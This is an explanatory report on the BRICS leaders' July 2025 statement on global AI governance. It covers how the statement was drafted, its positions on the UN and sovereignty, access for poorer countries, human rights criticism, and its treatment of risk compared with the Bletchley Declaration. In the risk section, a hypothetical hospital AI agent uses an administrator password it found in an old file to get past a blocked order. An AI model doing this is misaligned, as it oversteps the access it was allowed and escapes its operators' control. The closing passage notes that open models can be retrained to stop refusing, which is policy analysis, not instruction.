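# The BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (Rio de Janeiro, July 2025)

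## What is the Statement, and who wrote and promoted it?

The BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence ("the Statement") is a set of 21 short guidelines on how countries should govern non-military AI together. The leaders of BRICS, a group of eleven large developing and emerging economies, adopted it in Rio de Janeiro on Sunday 6 July 2025, the first day of a two-day summit chaired by Brazil. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025), an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called it the group's first leaders'-level consensus document on the subject. Some accounts put the adoption on a Saturday, on 7 July or even in June. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), a report from Rio for Brazil's public news agency, puts it on Sunday evening, and 6 July was a Sunday.

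The Statement is not binding. The BRICS leaders call its contents guidelines and attached no deadlines, money, reporting duties or penalties. They left countries to apply the guidelines through domestic law, existing international frameworks and technical standards, and promised to stay open to revising them. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*, Russia's chief BRICS negotiator, Sergey Ryabkov, has since said that the members are aligning their positions and principles but have no common AI rules. Any force the Statement has is political and comes from eleven governments with very different systems agreeing to the same words and undertaking to promote them together in other international forums.

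### How BRICS produces a text

BRICS began as Brazil, Russia, India and China. South Africa joined in 2011, then Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2024, and Indonesia in January 2025. The Bank of Russia lists Saudi Arabia only as an invited country, but Brazil counted it as a full member. According to BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*, on the Brazilian chairmanship's official site, the group has no founding treaty, budget or permanent secretariat. A different member takes the chair each January, sets the year's priorities and organises the summit.

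Each leader has a sherpa, a senior official who negotiates summit texts for them. According to SAIIA (2025), a South African foreign-policy institute, sherpas collect comments from their home ministries and steer the drafts up to the leaders. The chair can choose what the group discusses, but every decision needs consensus, so any of the eleven members can block a sentence, as two did in April 2025.

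### The five parts

After a preamble, the guidelines fall into five parts, each guideline with a title of its own.

- *On multilateralism, legitimacy, and digital sovereignty* has three guidelines. They deal with the central place of the United Nations, cooperation with companies and civil society under the lead of governments, and each country's right to make its own AI rules and build its own capacity.
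- *On market regulation, data governance, and access to technology* has six, on competition, data, access to AI and the money to develop it, intellectual property, open source, and technical standards.
- *On equity and sustainable development* has five. The subjects are infrastructure, uses of AI in fields such as health and farming, AI's environmental footprint, work, and education.
- *On ethical, trustworthy and responsible AI for the welfare of all* also has five, covering cultural and linguistic diversity, bias, human oversight, disinformation, and safety.
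- *The road ahead* has two. One concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though the leaders give no definition. The other sets out what BRICS countries will do next, mainly at the UN.

### From Brazil's proposal to the summit

In October 2024, at Kazan in Russia, BRICS leaders had already called for the UN to play a central role in governing AI (Beiriz and Siqueira, 2025, *Cooperação no campo da inteligência artificial*). Brazil then made AI governance one of six priorities for its year as chair, alongside health, trade and finance, climate change, reform of the UN's peace and security system, and the group's own institutions. BRICS Brasil's *Concept Note of Brazil's Chairship* (2025) already contains many of the Statement's themes: technology transfer, algorithmic bias, linguistic diversity, information integrity,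 and competition rules suited to digital platforms. It includes a plan for a leaders' declaration on climate finance, but not for one on AI.

President Lula da Silva announced on 26 February 2025, at the first sherpa meeting of the year in Brasília, that Brazil would propose a "Leaders' Declaration on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Development". In the combative *Speech by President Lula at the opening of the First Meeting*, he argued that AI must not become the monopoly of a few countries and companies, that BRICS should put the state back at the centre of the debate, and that digital sovereignty must prevail over "corporate greed". The foreign minister made a milder case at the same meeting. Vieira (2025), in *Address by Minister Mauro Vieira at the First BRICS Sherpas Meeting*, objected to a handful of actors dictating rules to which everyone else must adapt.

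Within a day, on 27 February, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato that China backed a larger role for BRICS countries in AI governance and that nobody should use the technology to maintain hegemony. The sherpas had unanimously approved Brazil's priorities, according to BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence*.

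The first public wording followed two months later. BRICS foreign ministers met in Rio on 28 and 29 April but could not agree on a joint declaration, so Brazil issued a text on its own authority as chair, BRICS's *Declaração da Presidência da Reunião de Ministros das Relações Exteriores/Relações Internacionais* (2025). ClimaInfo (2025), relaying a report in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*, traced the failure to Egypt and Ethiopia, which objected to a passage on the hopes of Brazil, India and South Africa for permanent seats on the UN Security Council. The disagreement was not over AI. Vieira said a chair's statement would allow careful negotiation of a declaration in July.

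A comparison of the April text with the final one gives the best available view of the negotiation. In its English version, the BRICS chair's statement has three paragraphs on AI and data. One sentence of about fifty words, a list of qualities that global AI governance must have ("representative, development-oriented, accessible, inclusive, dynamic, responsive" and so on), went into the Statement's preamble unaltered. Two other passages survived with changes:

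- The April call to strengthen AI governance through the UN became the heart of the first guideline. The leaders added a clause recognising the "complementary roles of regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks", that is, of arrangements in which companies, civil society and technical experts help to make the rules.
- The April passage in favour of open-source development acquired the condition "in line with national policies and priorities".

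Between April and July, the negotiators also changed the text from saying that global governance "must" mitigate risks to saying that it "should". They dropped a reference to General Assembly resolution 78/311, which China had sponsored, on building AI capacity in developing countries. Both edits are small, but they move towards wording that leaves each government more room, as one would expect from the consensus rule.

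So the core on the UN and sovereignty was in place by the end of April. The guidelines on copyright, work, education, the environmental footprint and AGI do not appear in those three paragraphs. They may have existed by then in a separate draft, since Brazil had been planning a separate text since February. Nóbrega, Brazil's ambassador to India, told a conference in New Delhi on 20 June that the declarations on AI and climate finance would be separate from the summit's general declaration and "brief and to the point", but the AI text grew to roughly 2,000 words. Keeping it separate also had a practical advantage, because a dispute over Security Council seats could block the general declaration without affecting the AI text.

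The sherpas held their third and last meeting before the summit in Rio from 30 June to 4 July, and left the AI text ready for the leaders. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that Vladimir Putin sent ministers and envoys in his place because of the International Criminal Court's warrant for his arrest, and that Xi Jinping chose not to attend. Lula opened the session on AI by returning to the February theme, saying that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The leaders then noted the Statement's adoption in the Rio Declaration, the summit's general text (BRICS, 2025).

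Bolivia, Cuba and Malaysia also endorsed the Statement as BRICS "partner countries", according to *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit, the Brazilian Chairmanship* (D'Auria, 2025). Partner countries attend some meetings and may endorse the group's texts without being members. BRICS had ten partners at the time, so most are absent from D'Auria's list.

### Who shaped the wording

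Lula launched the project and supplied its argument. Vieira presented it to the other members and ran the April ministerial meeting. Mauricio Lyrio, a career diplomat and Brazil's sherpa, handled the negotiation. He had done the same job for Brazil in the G20, the forum of the largest economies, and Brasil de Fato reported that the government preferred him to the previous BRICS sherpa, Eduardo Saboia, partly because of the contacts he had made there. Lyrio (2025), in *O Brasil aposta no diálogo, no consenso e na força*, explained that Brazil wanted results in much less than a year because the UN climate conference in Belém would take up the second half of 2025.

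The Statement lists no drafters, and the chairmanship's published accounts identify none below Lyrio. A foreign ministry's technology diplomats would ordinarily draft passages on interoperable standards or data governance.

The outside contributors are easier to identify. Ipea, the Brazilian government's economic research institute, held a workshop on AI governance on 21 February, five days before Lula's announcement. Desiderá, Direito and colleagues (2025), in *Ciclo de Oficinas Ipea*, list its five invited experts: Alba Cristina Melo, Antônio Carlos Diegues, Geber Ramalho, Luca Belli and Nicolo Zingales, all from Brazilian universities and research centres. Their recommendations went into the first draft of a paper that the BRICS Think Tanks Council, the group's official network of research institutes, sent to the leaders in early April. Digital sovereignty, open source and data governance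 appear in both the experts' recommendations and the Statement. The leaders did not commit to the experts' expensive proposals, which were shared supercomputers, regional cloud infrastructure and joint research centres.

Civil society had its own track, in which 120 organisations produced Conselho Civil do BRICS's *Caderno de Recomendações* (2025). Its group on AI and digital sovereignty had co-chairs from Brazil, Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates. The *Caderno* recommends an observatory to monitor high-risk uses of AI, language models trained on the languages of BRICS countries, and income support and job guarantees for workers displaced by automation. The Statement includes guidelines on decent work and multilingual data, but no observatory or guarantees. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the international stage of the civil society track ran in May and June,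 shortly before the sherpas finished the Statement on 4 July. Brazil had heard from such groups earlier, at the April sherpa meeting, which was the first to include civil society representatives.

The Statement may owe more to China than to Brazil, as the title of Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025) suggests. Trivium China is a firm that follows Chinese policy. The title refers to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023. United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows that China took the initiative to the UN five days later.

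The Statement resembles China's Global AI Governance Initiative. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes China's demand for "equal rights" to develop AI whatever a country's "size, strength or social system". The BRICS leaders similarly affirm that all countries may develop and use AI whatever their stage of economic development. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists a people-centred approach among the Chinese principles, and the BRICS leaders also commit to a "human-centered" approach. Both texts oppose bias and discrimination.

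But a great many governments would agree to these principles, and the more distinctive Chinese points are missing or faint. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI. The BRICS leaders say only that they want to avoid barriers to AI development and supply chains. According to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, China also wanted a system for testing AI based on its level of risk, which the Statement does not include. Other guidelines can be traced to other sources. Competition in digital markets was in Brazil's concept note, and BRICS ministers and working groups had discussed AI's effects on work at meetings in April.

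Brazil's concessions are the clearest sign that other members influenced the Statement. The concept note includes respect for human rights among the aims of AI governance, but the phrase "human rights" doesn't appear in the Statement. The leaders instead write of "fundamental rights" and "the rights and interests of humanity", the second of which was already in the April text. Lula's attack on large corporations is also absent, and the guidelines describe the private sector as a partner with which governments will "closely cooperate". The sherpas met in private, so we can only guess which members asked for these changes. The texts suggest that Brazil chose the subject, the separate format and most of the themes, but compromised on the wording to reach agreement. Trivium's "mirrors" fits the passages on sovereignty and equal access, but overstates the case for the Statement as a whole.

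## What does it ask for on the United Nations, sovereignty and the Global South?

The leaders want a single international home for AI governance and leave each country to make its own rules. Their argument runs through the preamble and the first three guidelines, roughly as follows:

1. AI can speed up development, provided that global governance deals with its risks and meets the needs of all countries, "especially those of the Global South", meaning the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.
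2. Too many separate initiatives, and disagreement among governments, may deepen the inequality between countries and weaken the legitimacy of global rules on digital technology.
3. The UN includes everyone, so international governance of AI should run through it, and developing countries should take part in its decisions.
4. Each state keeps its digital sovereignty, which includes the right to regulate AI at home and pursue technological autonomy.

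The complaint about competing initiatives is well supported. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that although governments, companies and international bodies have produced hundreds of guides and frameworks, only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones. For example, Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that by July 2025 no developing country had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international instrument on the subject, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped draft it. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, a commentary for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, identify travel expenses and visa rules as obstacles to taking part. They add that online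 attendance is a poor substitute because diplomats do much of the important talking in the corridors.

It is less clear that the UN would solve the problem. Every member state has a seat there, but Natorski found that involvement in the UN's AI work still varies with a country's diplomatic capacity. BRICS members have also contributed to the large number of initiatives. Natorski counts China's Global AI Governance Initiative among the new frameworks and lists India and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters of the Hiroshima process, run by the G7 group of rich democracies.

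A government can also support the UN as a forum while opposing what it produces. In the Statement, all eleven leaders reaffirm the importance of the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to Natorski, Russia and Iran had consistently tried to obstruct its negotiation, and both have opposed General Assembly resolutions on AI. The UN may appeal to such governments because nobody can easily write global rules there without them.

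### One forum and many national laws

The leaders write that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs", but they also "firmly support the right of all countries" to regulate for themselves. On a generous reading, these positions are compatible because the first concerns "global AI governance efforts", meaning rival international forums. One UN forum and nearly two hundred national AI laws would satisfy both. "At all costs" is still an exaggeration, since the same guideline accepts regional and multistakeholder frameworks as complementary to the UN.

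The conflict is harder to avoid in the guideline on competition, where BRICS also stresses "avoiding regulatory fragmentation". Separate national laws are the usual cause of such fragmentation. Suppose a company sells an AI tool for reading chest X-rays in all eleven BRICS countries. If each country has its own definition of a high-risk system and its own test, the company must prove eleven times that its product is safe. A large firm can afford this more easily than a start-up in Addis Ababa.

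The leaders want experts and governments to develop "interoperable standards and protocols" by consensus. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as how to measure a system's error rate or document its training data. Standards are interoperable when products and test results that follow one country's standard also work under another's. For the X-ray tool, a common standard could set the test images, the error measure and the report format, so that the company could test once and send the same report to eleven regulators.

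That would remove much of the duplicated cost, but no standard of this kind settles how many missed tumours are acceptable, who pays when the tool fails, or whether patients' data may leave the country. Those are political choices, and BRICS governments make them differently. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, compare the five earliest members, describing strict regulation with content control in China, legal test zones for new technology in Russia, light rules in India, a balance between innovation and rights in Brazil, and a framework still taking shape in South Africa.

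Even the saving on tests requires each regulator to agree to accept results from abroad. Agonnoude and colleagues recommend such a mutual recognition agreement, but the leaders did not include one in the Statement. Cooperation on standards was also at an early stage. In BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the leaders encourage their officials to finish negotiating a memorandum on standardisation. Interoperable standards therefore resolve the part of the tension that concerns technical compatibility, but not the disagreements about law.

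### The shorter version in the Rio Declaration

Paragraph 16 of the Rio Declaration summarises the Statement. Much of the wording is identical, which makes the differences easy to see.

| Subject | The Statement | Rio Declaration, paragraph 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The future that AI could bring | "more equitable" | "more prosperous" |
| Whose needs governance should address | all countries, "especially" the Global South | all countries, "including" the Global South |
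| International collaboration and access | "broad and inclusive" | "broad and inclusive", but also "in accordance with sovereign laws" |
| Competing governance initiatives | may worsen inequality and erode multilateralism | no mention |

These changes all weaken the case for redistribution. The world can become more prosperous while the gap between rich and poor countries grows, and the word "including" gives the Global South no priority. Because the phrase about sovereign laws comes directly after the promise of access, a government whose laws restrict the export of chips or data could argue that its restrictions are consistent with the paragraph.

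Still, the difference is one of degree, since the leaders had already written in the Statement's preamble that AI governance must respect sovereignty and "operate under national regulatory frameworks". Separate drafting may also explain some of the changes. But paragraph 16 is noticeably closer to a plain defence of sovereignty, and it is the version that most readers of the general declaration will see.

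### What a poorer country would gain

The demands for access to AI are the most concrete part of the Statement. To see how much they offer, suppose a low-income country outside BRICS wants a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works well in its main language and can help nurses and teachers. Little text in that language is available digitally. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that training a leading model costs millions of dollars and is forecast to cost a billion by 2027. The country's digital ministry therefore decides to adapt an existing model.

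**Computing power.** The ministry needs advanced chips or access to someone else's. The leaders call for cooperation to ease access to "AI technology and critical components". They do not define the components, though chips are the obvious candidate. No chip-producing country, including China, commits to supplying any.

The leaders want to remove barriers to finance for AI research. They also call for "domestic measures, including multilateral development banks" to reduce gaps in capacity and infrastructure, but a multilateral bank is not a domestic measure, and the wording leaves unclear who should pay. In the Rio Declaration, the leaders agreed to pilot a guarantee scheme within BRICS's own lender, the New Development Bank. The scheme would protect investors in infrastructure and sustainable development against some losses. It has a responsible body and a progress report due at the 2026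 summit, but it is not specific to AI, involves no new capital, and starts with the bank's own members. The ministry has no AI fund to apply to, though it might eventually get a guarantee for a data centre.

**Data.** To teach the model the language, the ministry needs newspapers, school books and radio recordings. The leaders support "equitable, agreed upon, safe, and secure access to quality data by developing countries", in line with an understanding on the data economy that BRICS reached the same year. They also call for cooperation on multilingual datasets. Access is still subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. Nobody has the job of collecting the data. In the Rio Declaration, BRICS goes a little further and proposes to share the "monetary and non-monetary benefits of data" among developing countries and their citizens, but it gives no formula for doing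 so.

The Statement fits the ministry's needs best on open models. The leaders encourage "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models", meaning general-purpose models that others can download, inspect and adapt. Open models are also easier to misuse, but they may be the only affordable option for a country that cannot train its own. Cardoso reported that BRICS was advocating open-source AI "with global sharing of technology and knowledge". That description is stronger than the guideline, which includes a condition about national policies. A government could tell its companies to keep their best models closed without breaching the guideline.

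**Copyright.** This guideline could help the country's writers and broadcasters but make the ministry's own project more expensive. The leaders want protection against unauthorised use of works by AI, "fair remuneration mechanisms", and transparency about a model's inputs and outputs. If a foreign company trains on the national radio archive, the broadcaster can cite this guideline when it asks for payment, but the ministry would also have to negotiate to use the archive. In the Rio Declaration the leaders repeat the demand for fair payment and add "while respecting the needs and priorities of developing countries", which might justify a discount or an exemption for public projects. They don't specify the rates, the exemptions or the body that would collect the money.

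The leaders want governments, standards organisations and UN agencies to write technical standards together, and they warn against standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. For a country with slow connections, that could mean standards suited to low-bandwidth systems, which Okolo and Raji recommend studying. The ministry would need to send engineers to the meetings, and the leaders offer no travel money. They also call connectivity a precondition for using AI anywhere. A country where most people are offline would probably need years of spending before the model reached many nurses.

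The lack of an administrator is surprising because BRICS already has AI bodies that might have done the work. The Rio Declaration mentions a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation and an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, but the Statement gives neither a task. Apart from the bank's general guarantee scheme, the ministry finds no budget, deadline or office to contact.

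The country does gain a set of agreed phrases to quote, for instance in a loan application or in talks with a technology company. Cardoso's report suggests that this was much of the purpose, since the guidelines are meant to shape the group's common position in negotiations with the rich countries that lead AI development. Such support has some value, but much less than a working model in the country's language. The joint programme of multilingual models that Agonnoude and colleagues propose for China, Russia and India would do far more.

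### Human rights and civil society

The main criticism concerns people's rights against their own governments. Rodrigues and colleagues compared the BRICS Statement with the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Twenty-four of them signed the joint statement, with Taiwan as an observer. The signatories include four Latin American countries, but no African country and not the United States.

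Rodrigues and colleagues found that human rights and civil society participation are central to the Coalition's text, while BRICS prioritizes digital sovereignty and its members' political and economic power. The Coalition also names specific tools, such as risk assessments and due diligence (companies checking for harm to people's rights and acting on what they find).

The contrast is fair overall but can be overstated. The Freedom Online Coalition also wants AI models suited to local languages, interoperable standards and protection for artists' copyright, so the ministry in the example would find some support there too, though nothing about chips or development finance.

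The more serious difference is over what governments may do. The Coalition's signatories call on states not to develop, use or export AI that can predictably undermine human rights, and mention arbitrary surveillance and information control. They also want people to be able to contest harmful decisions and seek redress. The BRICS leaders write about biased systems, fraud, cyberattacks and dependence on a few powerful actors, but not about state surveillance or freedom of expression. Rodrigues and colleagues observe that, on disinformation, BRICS favours an active role for public institutions in monitoring and correcting content, whereas the Coalition starts from free expression. If a government labels criticism "disinformation" and national law allows it, the critic will find little in the Statement to support a challenge.

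The first of two replies is that the Statement contains more on rights than the criticism implies. The leaders link the right to regulate with "upholding fundamental rights", refer to privacy and workers' rights, and want independent audits for bias. They endorse the UNESCO recommendation, which centres on human rights. In the Rio Declaration, on the same day, they also committed themselves to "human rights and fundamental freedoms for all". But that commitment also weakens the reply, because it shows that all eleven governments could accept the words "human rights", so the omission of those words from the AI text was probably a choice.

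The other reply is that governments should lead in making the rules. In an intergovernmental process, states negotiate and decide while others at most advise, whereas multistakeholder governance also gives non-state groups a share in the work. The BRICS leaders promise to cooperate with companies and civil society but insist on the "fundamental and leading role of governments". According to Natorski, the G77 and China, a coalition of developing countries at the UN, took a similar position in 2023, when it demanded a state-led process with equal participation for all states in the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact.

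The case for this is stronger than it may look from Europe. Okolo and Raji note that the dominant technology companies come mainly from the United States and China. If companies take part alongside states, those two countries may in effect be represented twice, while one seat per state at least gives Ethiopia the same formal standing as the United States. The alternatives are also less open than their supporters suggest. Natorski concludes that states keep the decisive role even in processes that they call multistakeholder. In the negotiation of the Council of Europe's convention, for example, the United States asked to exclude observers from the most sensitive stage.

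But equality among states does not guarantee a voice for the people inside them. If the government in the example neglected a minority language, its speakers would have a clearer claim under the Coalition's text than under the BRICS statement, because the Coalition refers to people's cultural rights in their native languages and the BRICS leaders refer to respect for the diversity "of all countries". Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that BRICS could learn from the Coalition's commitment to dialogue with civil society. The dispute has continued at the UN. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* that the Coalition later asked for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to be open, inclusive and grounded in human rights law.

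### Is BRICS an alternative regulator?

Some scholars see this as a third approach to regulation, beside the European Union's detailed law and the American reliance on companies to regulate themselves. Agonnoude and colleagues, who work at universities in Moscow, argue for this view using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different values agree on the same principles because each can interpret them to suit their own interests. They say that China and Russia take "inclusiveness" to mean resisting sanctions and obtaining advanced chips, while India takes "fairness" to mean technology for its own AI industry, and Brazil and South Africa associate fairness more with ethical guarantees and human rights.

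This explains well how such different governments could agree to 21 guidelines, but some of the evidence is weaker. Agonnoude and colleagues quote the leaders as opposing "discriminatory and unilateral restrictions" on technology, but the phrase is not in the English text of the Statement. The leaders explicitly condemn sanctions in the Rio Declaration instead, blaming them for "deepening the digital divide".

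Agonnoude and colleagues also counted key words in BRICS summit declarations from 2020 to 2025, and conclude that sovereignty has moved from general politics into the group's technology agenda. But mentions of sovereignty in passages on technology rose only from zero to two, and one of the two concerns satellites. The Statement would have been better evidence, since the title of its first part includes digital sovereignty.

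They conclude that BRICS offers an alternative way of making norms, in which members agree on non-binding texts and then promote them at the UN and elsewhere. This is a more modest claim than the phrase "alternative regulatory approach" suggests. They also see a remaining gap between the group's declarations and working mechanisms. Their conclusion seems right, because regulation has to settle cases on which the parties disagree, and an agreement that each government interprets for itself cannot do that.

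In February 2026, Russia supported a Chinese plan to create a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Agonnoude and colleagues see this as a sign of greater ambition and call it a step towards global institutions independent of the West. The organisation would also add another international body to a field where the BRICS leaders wanted to avoid duplication "at all costs".

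## How does it treat risk and safety?

The BRICS leaders treat the dangers of AI mainly as harms that people do with it or suffer from it, such as discrimination, deception, crime, lost work and dependence on a few suppliers. They say almost nothing about systems that their own operators cannot control. Apart from the paragraph on AGI, these are the main risks that BRICS names in the Statement:

| Risk | What the leaders fear | Their remedy |
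|---|---|---|
| Biased systems | discrimination, especially against women, minorities, disabled people, the young and the old | tools to find bias, independent audits, standards for assessing it |
| False content | manipulated opinion, unrest, loss of trust in institutions | tools that flag falsehoods quickly, media education, ethical guidelines and regulation |
| Work | job losses, more intense work, threats to workers' dignity | protect workers' rights, fit AI to people's skills |
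| Education | reliance on AI that weakens judgement | teach people to evaluate what AI produces |
| Environment | emissions, energy and water use, electronic waste | minimise the impact |
| Culture | misuse or distortion of knowledge and heritage | ethical frameworks, multilingual data, local talent |
| Misuse | fraud, cyberattacks, data manipulation | design systems so that people can detect and prevent it |

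Independent audits are the most demanding of these remedies, because someone outside the company has to check its work. For a bank's loan-scoring system, an auditor might compare the scores of women and men with the same income and repayment history. The leaders do not say who appoints the auditor, what data the bank must hand over, or what happens after a bad result. They mention independent audits only for bias, and propose no comparable check on whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

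The statement's language on the environment and workers is stronger than its commitments. One heading is "Environmental Sustainability is a Prerequisite", but the leaders set no target and do not ask data centres to publish their water use. They call it "imperative" to protect workers but do not say who should pay for retraining or lost wages. In April 2025, the BRICS members' public audit offices had already listed greater inequality, job loss and misinformation among the challenges of AI (BRICS SAIs, 2025).

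The Rio Declaration, the leaders' general statement, offers more on fraud and cyberattacks than their AI statement does. It urges all states to sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which is meant to help countries share electronic evidence, and welcomes negotiations on cooperation between national teams that respond to computer attacks. Neither passage mentions AI, but a prosecutor pursuing a gang that clones voices to defraud pensioners abroad would probably get more help from the convention than from any of the AI statement's 21 guidelines.

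### Human authority and long-term risks

The leaders promise a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". As an example of such oversight, Agonnoude and colleagues recount that Vladimir Putin saw a possible use for AI in setting Russia's key interest rate but insisted that a human make the final choice and bear responsibility for it.

Such a rule settles who is answerable, but it does not ensure that the person can tell when the advice is wrong. A central banker who approves every recommendation has only nominal authority. The leaders touch on this problem in the guideline on education, where they worry that "excessive reliance" on AI may affect people's decision-making. But their remedy, lessons in digital literacy and critical thinking, is mainly for teachers and learners, not the officials who will have to supervise AI.

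Supervision is harder with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. BRICS Brasil's *Artificial intelligence governance in BRICS* called it essential to consider their impact, but the leaders do not mention them. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to order supplies by Friday. The purchasing system blocks the order, so the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it. Nobody had a criminal purpose, so the passage on "malicious uses" does not apply. The principle of human authority covers the case, but no guideline in the statement requires the hospital to test the agent beforehand or report what happened.

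The leaders' reference to "both immediate and long-term risks" is broad enough to cover such failures and far worse ones. But it appears in a subordinate clause of a sentence whose main point is that countries must promote innovation and access. Countries are also to address the risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", so a government that considered a model's test results too sensitive to share could keep them secret without departing from the guideline. Because the leaders do not define long-term risks, one government can take the phrase to mean mass unemployment and another can take it to mean the loss of control over AI.

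### The AGI paragraph

The statement discusses AGI in two sentences, under the title "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI". The leaders want AGI to be researched ethically and deployed responsibly, with the aim of speeding up economic growth, especially in developing countries, and making progress on social problems. They warn that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence".

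This warning assumes that AGI does what its owners want. If two companies owned systems able to do the work of most engineers, lawyers and programmers, other countries would have to rent that labour at the owners' price, and could lose access in a trade dispute. That is a serious danger, and the concern follows from the leaders' complaints about unequal access to AI. But the leaders do not mention the separate danger of a system that pursues goals nobody intended, or that its owners cannot shut down, and their prudence does not include any test, limit or pause.

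The omission matters because the two dangers call for different remedies. Giving more countries AGI would reduce its concentration, but it would also make control harder to ensure, because every additional developer could make a fatal mistake. For control, a few closely watched developers might be safer. One could reply that a monopolist may be careless too, and that countries could share the benefits of AGI, or decisions about its use, without each building a system. The leaders do not make that argument or acknowledge the choice between remedies.

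The paragraph is close to Lula's February warning about monopolies, which Patrick reports in *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform* also appears in Brazil's concept note. "A few actors" is vaguer than Brazil's references to companies and countries, and may have been easier for China, home to several leading developers, to accept. Rodrigues and colleagues go further and find in the Statement a call to distribute AI research in a "multipolar" way, with the Global South in the lead. That is a plausible reading of the Statement's spirit, but the leaders used neither phrase when discussing AGI.

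BRICS governments were familiar with the idea of losing control of AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, describes official Chinese documents as addressing "the risks of technological loss of control". Its contributors included specialists from universities in Brazil and Russia.

### Compared with the Bletchley Declaration

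Six of the eleven BRICS members had also endorsed a warning about control of AI two years earlier. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed in Britain by 28 countries and the European Union, lists Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only the first three belonged to BRICS at the time. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Russia and South Africa are not listed.

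The Bletchley signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They attributed this risk partly to misuse and partly to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might not do what people want.

| Subject | BRICS, 2025 | Bletchley, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | only a general principle of human authority | named as a risk |
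| Biological or chemical misuse | no mention | special concern about biotechnology; chemical weapons not named |
| Safety tests for advanced models | no mention | yes, but no requirement to test before release |
| Capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards | no mention | no mention |
| Incident reporting | no mention | no mention |
| Safety institutes | no mention | a research network and public-sector expertise, but no institutes by name |
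| Duties on developers | none on any named company or type of developer | "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of the most capable AI; no company named |
| Job losses | named | employment appears only as a field where AI is in use |
| AI's own environmental footprint | named | no mention |
| Concentration and dependence | named | no mention |

The Bletchley text is stronger on extreme risks than the BRICS statement, but it is not a complete safety regime either. It allows for differences in "national circumstances" and sets no penalties.

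Of the measures missing from both texts, incident reporting would have been relatively easy to include. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from Geneva's Graduate Institute, lists it among the most feasible forms of cooperation because governments don't have to share sensitive details or computing power. That should suit a group as protective of sovereignty as BRICS. The World Internet Conference cites a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Wider press coverage probably explains part of the increase, but it is hard to know how much without common reporting rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also calls for coordinated incident response and for evaluation criteria that countries can compare.

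The leaders backed the scientific panel that the UN was already planning instead of setting up a BRICS body. Mukherjee, in *Bridging the AI Divide*, proposes an alternative, a permanent "AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative", which would be a scientific panel based in the Global South.

The Statement neglects the gravest risks from AI, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. That pandemic would also hit poor countries, which have fewer hospitals to cope with it. BRICS shares responsibility for the most capable models, because Chinese companies are among those building them.

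The leaders also named harms that had received too little attention. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that governments have long neglected the AI divide and fair access to technology, and that the United States and Europe rarely discuss building other countries' digital capacity. But the Bletchley signatories gave a paragraph to capacity building and the digital divide, and also covered bias and deceptive content. The argument that harms were neglected is stronger for job losses, the water and electricity that data centres consume, and dependence on foreign suppliers. Some of these harms can already be observed, as when a translator loses her clients to a chatbot.

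The leaders left out extreme risks, though none of this required them to. A government can protect workers and also test models for dangerous abilities, and six of the eleven governments had already accepted suitable wording on these risks at Bletchley.

### Open models and misuse

The leaders' aims conflict most directly over open-source AI, which they support while also wanting people to be able to detect and prevent misuse. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close a fraudster's account. Once it publishes the model, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy. The company can't see what people do with that copy or take it back, and a skilled user can often retrain it to stop refusing to help with crime.

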